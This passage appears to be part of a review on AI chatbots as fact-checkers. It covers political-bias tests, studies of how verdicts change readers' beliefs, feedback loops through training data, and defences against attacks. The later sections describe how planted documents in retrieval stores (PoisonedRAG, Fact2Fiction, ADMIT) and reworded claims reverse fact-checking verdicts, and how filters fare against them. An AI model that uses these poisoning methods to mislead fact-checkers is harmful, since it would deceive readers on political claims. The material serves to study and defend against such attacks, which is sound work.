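Loaded wording can appear in a model's justification too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists patterns such as hedging inconvenient facts more than convenient ones, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. A justification could be slanted in these ways even when the verdict is right, and a test that scores only verdicts would miss the slant.

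### When one party's claims fare worse

Chatbots seem to rate posts by Republicans as less accurate in everyday use, according to *@grok is this true?*, a 2025 study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that AlDahoul and Zaki cite. People disagree about whether such a gap shows bias.

A fact-checker may reject more of one party's posts because more of them are false. Suppose it rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, regardless of party. If 30% of the submitted posts from party A and 45% of those from party B are false, it will reject 34% of A's posts and 46% of B's. This 12-point gap involves no bias, and a system that rejected equal shares would have to treat one party more harshly. The submitted posts may also be a poor sample of what each party says, because users choose which ones to question, just as fact-checkers choose which claims enter their archives.

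Testers can avoid part of this problem by comparing errors instead of verdicts, measuring how often the system rejects true claims and accepts false ones from each party. This requires reference labels, which may themselves be slanted. If human fact-checkers were stricter with party B on borderline claims, a model that copied their slant would appear perfectly accurate, and a fair model would appear to favour B. The close agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact described earlier makes large individual errors less likely, but it can't rule out a slant that both organisations share.

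A paired-claim test avoids both objections because it keeps the claim the same and needs no reference label. But it can detect only bias linked to the feature that changes. A model might be too strict with any claim that helps conservatives, whoever makes it, and still pass a test that swaps only the speaker's name.

Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, built a dataset to look for political bias. It contains pairs of simple, logically equivalent inferences, one with a conclusion that favours the left and the other with one that favours the right. A model that reasons well should treat both the same way.

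| What the tester compares | What the design can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on each party's real posts | Very little, though it shows that a gap exists in real use | Accuracy of the posts, users' choice of posts, bias |
| Errors against reference labels | That one party simply makes more false claims | Slanted labels, harder claims from one party |
| The same claim from different speakers | Differences in the claims, slanted labels | Bias against what a claim says |
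| The same facts in different words | Differences in the underlying facts | Whether the new words changed the meaning |
| Equivalent inferences with opposite conclusions | Disputed facts and labels | Whether the results apply to real fact-checks |
| The same base model after different post-training | The base model as the source of the difference | Which training data caused it |

A strong case for political bias would combine several of these kinds of evidence. Studies have found a gap in real use, but there is little evidence from paired tests that change only the party on recent commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to bias.

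### Even-handedness tests from AI laboratories

AI companies have published their own tests of political bias, partly under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic promoted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposite sides, for instance by asking for one essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Separate scores covered refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

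Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude with other companies' models is less reliable than its comparison among Claude models. It tested the Claude models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Businesses that build on Claude can replace this system prompt with their own, so the scores don't apply to every fact-checker that uses Claude.

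OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst-scoring older models were o3 at 0.138 and GPT-4o at 0.107. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than the earlier models' scores. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

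OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political answers that show bias would be more informative.

Both companies used their own models as graders. A news article on OpenAI's test, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that GPT-5 itself learned from sources that expressed opinions. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Röttger and colleagues found that models from different companies take strikingly similar political stances, so two models may agree because they share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders also differed on what counted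 as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes gave that rating to a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Neither test measures whether factual verdicts are correct. Anthropic lists accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the even-handedness score rewards similar treatment of the two sides, which can conflict with accuracy. Some prompts ask what research supports a position. If nearly all the good research supports one side, equally confident and detailed answers for both sides would score well but misrepresent the evidence. OpenAI's five categories don't include factual errors either, and its test leaves out web search, which supplies much of the evidence a chatbot uses to check a recent claim.

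## How skewed verdicts can reinforce existing beliefs

A skewed verdict could do lasting damage if it feeds a cycle. Suppose a user who distrusts a politician asks a chatbot about one of her true statements, and the chatbot rates it false. The user trusts her less and asks the same chatbot about her again. Later, the chatbot's developer trains a successor on its old verdicts.

For skewed verdicts to reinforce existing beliefs in this way, people must choose checkers or claims that suit their views, the verdicts must change what people believe, and later systems must use those verdicts as data. Researchers have measured people's choices and the changes in their beliefs. They have also shown that biased labels can lead to more biased labels in other tasks, but apparently have not shown this in fact-checking.

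### Who asks which chatbot

The largest record of people's choices comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand mentioned in the previous section. It covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

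People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Republicans therefore often asked about posts from their own side, which doesn't fit the idea that people use fact-checks only against opponents. Part of the pattern may reflect whose posts get the most attention on X.

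The choice of bot matters only if the bots give different answers. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. Wack and Warren found closer agreement when they ran Perplexity's search model on about 600 posts that Grok had already judged. Among the claims it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

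Republicans who prefer Grok don't seem to get more favorable verdicts, however, because both bots tended to rate Republicans' posts as less accurate. People are choosing bots along party lines, but there is no sign here that each side gets the verdicts it would like.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did about as well as the humans. Wack and Warren cite a revised version of the study, from September 2026, which covers 1,555,275 requests and includes 188 posts rated by three professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% between fact-checkers. The gap narrowed to 1.4 percentage points, but this may be due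 to the larger sample or to testing a different version of Grok.

A single verdict usually reaches few people. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X and found that its replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked. They also found that 76.8% of users had asked only once. That figure is probably too high, because a random sample misses many of each user's other requests. Even so, few people on X seem to have consulted Grok constantly then.

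Wack and Warren used software to classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post, and they may not care much about the answer.

### Accurate on falsehoods, but no help to readers

To find out whether verdicts change beliefs, researchers have to assign the verdicts at random. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

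Within each of these groups, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks that a person had written. The main measure was discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Yet discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw its fact-checks than among those who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people could choose whether to look, discernment hardly changed. The human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

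The table shows how belief changed among people who always saw ChatGPT's answers.

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |

The human-written fact-checks helped mostly because they raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it could do little to raise belief in them. It was better at rejecting false headlines, but even the human-written fact-checks barely reduced belief in those.

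People lost confidence in true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and they became more likely to believe false headlines when it was unsure about them. Many of the unsure answers said that something was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support.

The first of these harmful effects rests on only four headlines, and the second on only two. The comparison between ChatGPT and human-written fact-checks is also rather unfair, because the human-written ones were always correct and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues collected the data on the human-written fact-checks about a year after the rest. The version of ChatGPT they used, 3.5, had no search tool.

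When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened them were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the false headlines it had correctly rejected than those who didn't. This is consistent with fact-checks reinforcing existing beliefs, and DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds. But people weren't randomly assigned to open the fact-checks, and those who did may simply have been more inclined to believe headlines in general.

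Later systems seem to change beliefs more successfully. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The effect of a verdict can therefore depend on the reputation of the bot that gives it.

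### Chatbots configured to take a side

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this more directly with a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot built from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each chatbot searched only news sites from its side and was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Participants rated their trust in each political headline on a five-point scale before and after discussing it with a chatbot.

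In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. In the other, 293 people chose one after seeing examples of the outlets each would search. Most liberals (88.8%) and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the chatbot that matched their politics, and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots used | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
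| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. This makes it possible to estimate how a skew in errors would affect trust. If a checker confirms a share a of one group's true claims and rejects the rest, the average change in trust, using the figures from the first experiment, is

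0.93a − 0.96(1 − a)

If the checker confirms 90% of one group's true claims and 80% of another's, readers' trust in those claims would rise by 0.74 points for the first group and 0.55 for the second. The checker's errors alone would therefore create a gap of 0.19 points between the groups. This estimate assumes that people respond to each verdict in the same way whatever the checker's overall record.

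The chatbot's politics made little difference. After correct verdicts, trust in headlines moved in the right direction even when the chatbot was on the opposite political side from the participant. The main exception, in the first experiment, was that trust in true headlines far from the participant's own politics rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

But both chatbots also had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both judged at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones correctly. People who chose their own side's chatbot usually got the same verdict the other would have given. A chatbot biased towards falsehoods popular with its own side might have a very different effect, but these experiments didn't include one.

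Inconclusive verdicts also had different effects here than in the trial by DeVerna and colleagues. The label "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first but raised it by 0.19 in the second. Readers may be more likely to take a bare label at the start of an answer as a warning than a sentence saying that something is possible. Operators can't assume that a verdict of "not enough evidence" leaves readers' opinions unchanged.

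### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

People may also resist a correct verdict because someone has told them the chatbot is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

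Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added accurate details about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the effect of the conversation by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. A general notice that AI systems may be biased, which named no party, made no measurable difference.

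People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans who had read no warning were already more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 were the same in every group, so a reputation for bias can protect a false belief from correction even if the correction is sound. This gives politicians an easy way to weaken fact-checks they dislike. Still, the chatbot kept more than 70% of its persuasive effect under the stronger warning. The experiment tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people over several rounds, and a short verdict under a post might be easier or harder to dismiss.

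### Progressive and conservative readers

Some research suggests that AI fact-checks work better on progressives than on conservatives. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts about subjects such as vaccines and immigration, with a fact-check by an AI system, a fact-check by a person, or none. The AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the news source's reputation.

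This doesn't mean that conservatives ignored the AI. The posts were also drawn from 2020 and 2022 news, before most people had used a chatbot to check a claim.

A more recent experiment found an advantage for AI labels among Republicans. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed them invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Participants could like, share or comment on the posts in a simulated social network. In the main analysis, which left out people who never engaged with any post, unlabeled false posts had an engagement rate of 57.5%. An AI label lowered it by 2.3 percentage points and a label from other users by 2.1 points. A label from independent fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

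These effects are small, but they go against what we would expect if verdicts reinforced existing beliefs, because the posts came from the participants' own side. Labels also widened the gap in engagement between true and false posts. Hegemann measured engagement, not belief, so the results don't directly contradict those of Shan and colleagues.

Research on corrections in general has found similar results. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Martel and David Rand of more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced sharing of false headlines by more than 16%. He, Horne and Nevo reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that party loyalty sometimes weakens a correction but rarely reverses its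 effect.

People don't generally cling to their beliefs when a checker contradicts them. This helps when the verdict is right, but it also means that a skewed checker could mislead people who don't share its slant, since readers of all parties tend to accept its wrong verdicts too.

### When verdicts become training data

The rest of the cycle doesn't depend on readers. Developers need labelled claims, and an existing fact-checker can produce them far more cheaply than people can.

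Suppose a checker judges 1,000 true claims from each of two groups, A and B, and wrongly rejects 200 of A's and 100 of B's. Engineers then train a new checker on these verdicts. For simplicity, this example leaves out the false claims they would also use.

If the successor learns to reproduce the verdicts, it will reject about 20% of A's true claims and 10% of B's. As with slanted human labels, a test against the old verdicts would fail to reveal the problem, because a successor that repeats every mistake will score 100%, while one that judges all 2,000 claims correctly will score only 85%.

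The gap may also grow or disappear, because a classifier normally assigns each kind of claim its most likely label. If the 200 mistakes on A's claims follow no pattern, about 80% of A's claims of every kind will be labeled "supported". The classifier will then label all of A's claims "supported", and the gap will disappear.

But suppose that 150 of the mistakes involve claims that cite a local radio station, and that A made only 200 such claims. The classifier learns that these claims are usually refuted and rejects all 200. If the other mistakes follow no pattern, the classifier doesn't learn them. It now rejects 20% of A's true claims and none of B's, so the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points.

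Bias has grown in this way in image labelling. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes experiments in which a model's own labels went back into its training data. One task was to label the people in pictures of various activities. For activities in which women were 20–40% of the people shown, the share that the model labelled female fell below 10% within 16 rounds of this feedback.

Mixing in accurate human labels should limit the damage. If the old checker supplies a share m of the training labels, and the successor reproduces the average pattern and adds a gap b of its own, then

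new gap = m × old gap + b

If each new system adds b points to the gap and a share m of its labels comes from the previous system, the gap settles at b / (1 − m) over many generations. For example, if the first gap is 10 points and each new system adds two, the gap shrinks to four points when half of the labels come from the previous system and grows to 20 when nine-tenths do.

There appears to be no direct evidence of this loop in fact-checking, as no published study seems to have traced a real checker's skewed verdicts into a successor's training data and then measured the successor's verdicts. The data needed for such a loop does exist. Grok publishes its answers on X, where developers could collect them, and Wack and Warren have released their coding of Grok's verdicts for other researchers to use.

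Human judgments may also be getting scarcer on X, where users write and rate corrections to posts through a system called Community Notes. According to the news site Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. Other changes at X could also have contributed to the decline. If AI verdicts replace human ones, m will rise for any system that learns from this material.

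Users' ratings of answers could create a different loop. Developers use these ratings to train chatbots, so if Republicans mostly rate one model's answers and Democrats mostly rate another's, each model could learn to give the answers that its raters' party prefers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) discusses this possibility and cites research in which political identity influenced people's choice of model even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The requests on X show that this sorting has begun, but they don't show whether it is driving Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts apart.

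## Safeguards inside the fact-checking system

Operators can add safeguards at every step between the claim and the verdict, but researchers have tested few of them against deliberate attacks. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found published defences for only 13 of the 53 attacks they listed. These included ten of the 38 attacks on claims and two of the 13 on evidence.

### Restating the claim

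Before searching, a fact-checker can rewrite the claim in plain, specific words. It can replace descriptions with names, undo double negatives, remove slogans and add a date and place. This should help it check adversarial claims that hide a name or obscure the main point.

Ou and colleagues, who developed the DECEIVE-AFC attack, propose a similar safeguard that would check how the system has interpreted the claim, whether its search queries fit and whether the evidence is credible, and would correct any errors. They also propose training models on pairs of plain and adversarial claims. They haven't tested either proposal.

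The AtomEval experiments offer some indirect support, since most misleading rewordings no longer fooled the fact-checker after GPT-4.1 restored the missing facts. But restoring those facts required knowing the original claim, and an operator normally sees only the reworded version. If that version no longer identifies the person or place, the system has to guess or ask the user. A wrong guess produces a verdict on a different claim. Restating the claim also requires an extra model call and can drop a word, such as "about", that affects whether the claim is true.

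Rewording the claim does little against planted evidence. In tests by He and colleagues, the attacker planted texts written for one wording of each claim, and the system then checked a paraphrase. When the false texts made up 1% of the store, paraphrasing reduced the share of verdicts reversed by their Fact2Fiction attack from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. The older PoisonedRAG attack worked about as well with the paraphrase as without it on both systems. The search tool compares meanings, so a paraphrase still matches most of the same documents.

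### Searching with several queries

Running several queries gives the system more chances to find a page that the attacker didn't prepare for. This helps less against an attack such as Fact2Fiction, which plants documents for the likely sub-questions.

Rephrasing the query isn't enough either. Wu and colleagues used ADMIT to attack a query-writing agent, and it reversed 37–65% of the agent's verdicts even with the fewest planted passages. They suggest that such agents are driven to reach a confident answer even when the evidence conflicts.

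Another option is to combine embedding search with the word-matching tool BM25, as in Quin+, which Liu and colleagues describe. Quin+ found relevant articles more reliably after researchers had added distracting ones to the collection. However, BM25 retrieved every planted passage in the ADMIT tests, so adding it would not have kept those passages out.

Extra searches take time and money. Schlichtkrull notes that journalists often cite cost as a barrier to using automated fact-checking. He suggests reserving full checks for claims with high stakes or real uncertainty, and consulting existing fact-checks first, because false claims often recur.

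### Replacing the open web with curated evidence

An operator can also have the system search a collection of documents chosen in advance for their reliability. An attacker then has to get a false document into that collection, which is harder than publishing a web page.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of curated evidence, and comes from the team behind the headline experiment in the previous section. The team evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

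For the curated collection, GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles. A search tool then gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. The table shows macro F1 scores for some of the models. The scores with curated evidence are from tests that used six summaries per claim.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Curated evidence | Web search and curated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
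| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 | Not tested |

When answering from memory, no model scored above 0.38, and reasoning models did only slightly better than standard ones. Web search helped the GPT models a lot but not the Gemini models, which almost never linked to a source. These models are now old, and newer ones may search much better.

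Across 35 comparisons, curated evidence raised macro F1 by an average of 233% over the same model without it. This average depends heavily on how low each model started. Llama 3.2 11B gained 351% with nine summaries but reached only 0.66, while GPT-4o with web search gained 21% and reached 0.92. GPT-4o mini scored lower with both web search and curated evidence than with curated evidence alone, so adding web search to good evidence doesn't always help.

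The test was also easier than checking a new claim. The summaries came from PolitiFact's own articles about the claims, and each ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The search tool placed the matching article among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could do well by recognising the right summary and copying its verdict. The web-search results had a milder form of the same problem, since GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

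These scores show that models can look up a published fact-check, which is useful when an old rumour returns, but not how well they would judge a claim that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news. Leaving the matching article out of the collection would have given a better idea of how much the other articles help.

A curated collection also inherits its curator's choices. One built from PolitiFact takes on PolitiFact's selection of claims, its standards for each label and its focus on American politics. If the curator is harsher on one party, a model that follows the collection will be too. Using several curators would reduce dependence on any one, but someone would still have to choose them and decide what to do when they disagree.

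A curated collection can also be poisoned, as the ADMIT tests on fixed collections showed. How much protection it gives depends on who can add or edit documents. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test an attack on their collection.

### Filtering suspicious text

Filters are meant to remove planted documents after the search and before the model evaluates the evidence. Filters that judge documents by style have mostly failed. Wu and colleagues tested a fake-news detector on 500 planted and 500 genuine passages from each collection, and it labelled nearly all the planted ones as real. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, missed more than 80% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged over 60% of the genuine ones.

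Comparing the retrieved documents with one another works better. A filter tested by He and colleagues sorts each search's results into two groups by meaning and removes the group whose texts are more alike, on the assumption that an attacker's texts resemble each other. The table shows the filter's effect when false texts made up 1% of the store. The last column includes verdicts that changed to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

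| System | Attack | Verdict fully reversed | Any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% → 10.0% | 47.6% → 35.3% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% → 26.0% | 55.8% → 47.2% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% → 13.9% | 53.6% → 29.6% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% → 26.6% | 65.3% → 47.5% |

The filter was less effective against Fact2Fiction, probably because that attack generates different documents for different sub-questions. On DEFAME, the filter reduced Fact2Fiction's full reversals by 16 percentage points but wrong verdicts overall by only nine. In many of the remaining cases, the system avoided the attacker's verdict but still did not reach the right one.

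In November 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a filter called GLAD that makes nearly the opposite assumption. It treats sentences as suspicious if they differ from the rest of the evidence. GLAD scores 20 retrieved sentences and passes the ten least suspicious to the classifier:

suspicion = 0.5 × difference in meaning + 0.5 × difference in vocabulary

Both differences are scaled from 0 to 1 within each set of results. GLAD removed 70–86% of the planted sentences. Discarding ten of the 20 at random would remove about half, so GLAD beat chance by less than it first appears. An earlier filter, RAGDefender, had a published detection rate of 94% against other attacks but caught only 27–38% of these sentences.

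On LIAR-RAW, GLAD restored 73–80% of the F1 score that the classifier had lost because of the planted sentences. If F1 falls from 0.28 to 0.15, for example, a 75% recovery brings it back to about 0.25. GLAD had little effect on accuracy when the evidence was clean. But the planted sentences were only in the training evidence, so the result doesn't show how well GLAD would catch a false page in a live search.

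An attacker who knows which filter a system uses could adapt to it. Varied documents are harder to catch with a filter that looks for tight groups, and a large set of similar documents may get past a filter that looks for outliers. Both filters can also remove honest evidence. Several accurate reports of one event may form a tight group, and the first accurate report to contradict a popular rumour may look like an outlier.

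Other methods act after the model has answered. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes ways to trace a wrong answer to the documents responsible and to detect poisoning from a model's internal activity. Tracing could help an operator remove those documents from its collection. Detecting poisoning this way requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models generally don't have.

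### Scoring and diversifying sources

Information about who published a document may be more useful than its text. Schlichtkrull's test of misleading documents also measured the separate effects of his refutations and source warnings. The table shows the average share of documents that the 19 models passed on to users.

| Information added | Misleading documents passed on |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
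| Refutation | 39.0% |
| Source warning | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model, although a real system would have to find this information itself.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, ADMIT, targeted only the text of the evidence, whereas real fact-checkers can also consider its publisher and date. A live system with good source information might resist ADMIT better than their results suggest. It would have to score the site that published the page, not the outlet named in the text, because one of the planted passages attributes an invented story about the film *The Wolf of Wall Street* to Reuters.

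Scores for whole websites are also a poor guide to individual comments on Reddit, and a new local news site may have no score at all. Using these scores may affect the political mix of the evidence too. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with web search tended to cite highly rated sources that leaned left, even when the analysis excluded PolitiFact. They couldn't tell whether this came from bias in the models or search tools, or from a link between reliability and political leaning among the available sources. A stricter minimum score could unintentionally strengthen the pattern.

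A fact-checker's sources should be diverse as well as reliable, because ten sites that repeat one press release provide only one source. *GPE* instructed the agent that collected evidence for its benchmark to prefer sources that complement each other, look for original documents and avoid retellings of the same story. *GPE* used these instructions to build a dataset and did not test them as a defence. Tracing each story to its origin also takes extra work.

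### Seeking evidence on both sides

The GPE agent also searches separately for evidence that supports a claim and evidence that refutes it, and looks for counter-evidence when its results are one-sided. This should help with leading questions, which tend to produce searches for only one answer. It isn't enough when one side consists of planted documents, because the model still has to choose between the two sides.

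The results depend heavily on how the system combines the two sides. Wu and colleagues tested three methods on GPT-4o, with ten retrieved passages, up to five of them planted. The table shows the share of verdicts that ADMIT reversed.

| Claims | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
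| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

In the first method, the model judges each passage separately and the majority verdict is accepted. This made the attack much more successful. If the model reads five planted passages and five genuine ones, but two of the genuine ones contain too little to settle the claim, the attacker wins by five votes to three.

Voting by group reduces the advantage of planting many passages. Software sorts the ten passages into three groups by meaning, and each group gets one vote. Several planted passages that make the same point may then count only once.

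In the third method, the model first writes a passage from memory and adds it to the evidence. It then groups all the passages, gives each group a verdict and a confidence score, and chooses the verdict with the highest score. This helped most on FEVER, probably because the model already knew many of those facts. It would have less to add on recent news. Even with the better method for each collection, ADMIT still reversed 33–52% of verdicts.

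### Training on adversarial examples

Training can teach a model to recognise tricks it has seen before. Most of the evidence comes from older classifiers. According to Liu and colleagues, a method called CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy on some adversarial claims by about ten percentage points. It trains one model on the claim alone and another on the claim with evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's to reduce the influence of the claim's wording.

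Such gains may not carry over to new attacks, since an attacker can choose a trick that the training didn't include. RAGDefender is a filter, not a trained classifier, but its poor results against the sentences that Qazi and colleagues planted show how a defence can fail when the attack changes. Training also requires access to the model and correctly labelled adversarial examples, and a newsroom that uses a commercial chatbot may have neither. Ou and colleagues' proposal to train on paired claims would need the same kind of data, and it would have to be tested on styles of rewording that the training left out.

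### Comparing verdicts across wordings and models

A fact-checker can check several versions of a claim and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes from "supported" to "refuted" when the system restates the claim plainly, there is a problem with at least one version. Comparing the justifications may also help, because in the DECEIVE-AFC tests they changed more after successful attacks than after failed ones.

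Agreement across different wordings of a claim is less informative. All the versions may retrieve the same planted page, as the small effect of paraphrasing in the Fact2Fiction tests suggests. The system may also make the same mistake on every version if it can't work out who the claim is about.

Asking several models has a similar weakness. Suppose three models each give a wrong verdict on 20% of claims, and there are only two possible verdicts. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on

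0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8% of claims. But suppose a shared planted page misleads all three on 15% of claims, and their remaining errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but now all three agree on a wrong verdict for about 15% of claims, nearly 19 times as many.

The ADMIT results show that this is a practical concern, since passages refined against GPT-4o also misled the other ten models. Models that don't share a search tool may still have learned from the same web pages and fact-checks, so they may share the same false beliefs or political biases.

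Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* describes a system in which separate agents analyse the claim, find evidence, criticise it and reach a judgment, but notes that such systems still depend on the quality of the search and the reliability of the sources.

A better comparison would use different evidence as well as different models. For example, one model could search the open web while another used a curated archive, and disagreement between them could trigger a human review. The number of runs grows quickly, since checking three wordings with three models takes nine. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement against an attack.

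### Declining to judge

When evidence is thin, the safest verdict is often "not enough evidence". ADMIT worked best on claims that GPT-4o had been unable to judge before the attack, so a system that required strong, independent evidence before giving a definite verdict could block many of these attacks.

Current models don't reliably withhold a verdict on their own when the evidence conflicts. In one test on FEVER claims, Wu and colleagues found that a single planted passage reversed 43% of verdicts and changed only another 4% to "not enough information". With five planted passages, the figures were 81% and 10%. The models usually chose a side despite the conflict.

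DeVerna and colleagues told their models to answer "not enough information" when the curated summaries weren't relevant. The models sometimes gave that answer when the matching article was present, and often gave a verdict when it was missing. The search found the right article for about 97% of claims, so the high overall scores largely hide the second problem.

Liu and colleagues report that training classifiers on altered evidence raised their macro F1 by up to 16.8 points on recognising when something important was missing. An operator could also set a fixed rule, such as requiring two sources with separate origins. This would be easier for users to understand, but it could reject a claim that a single official record proves.

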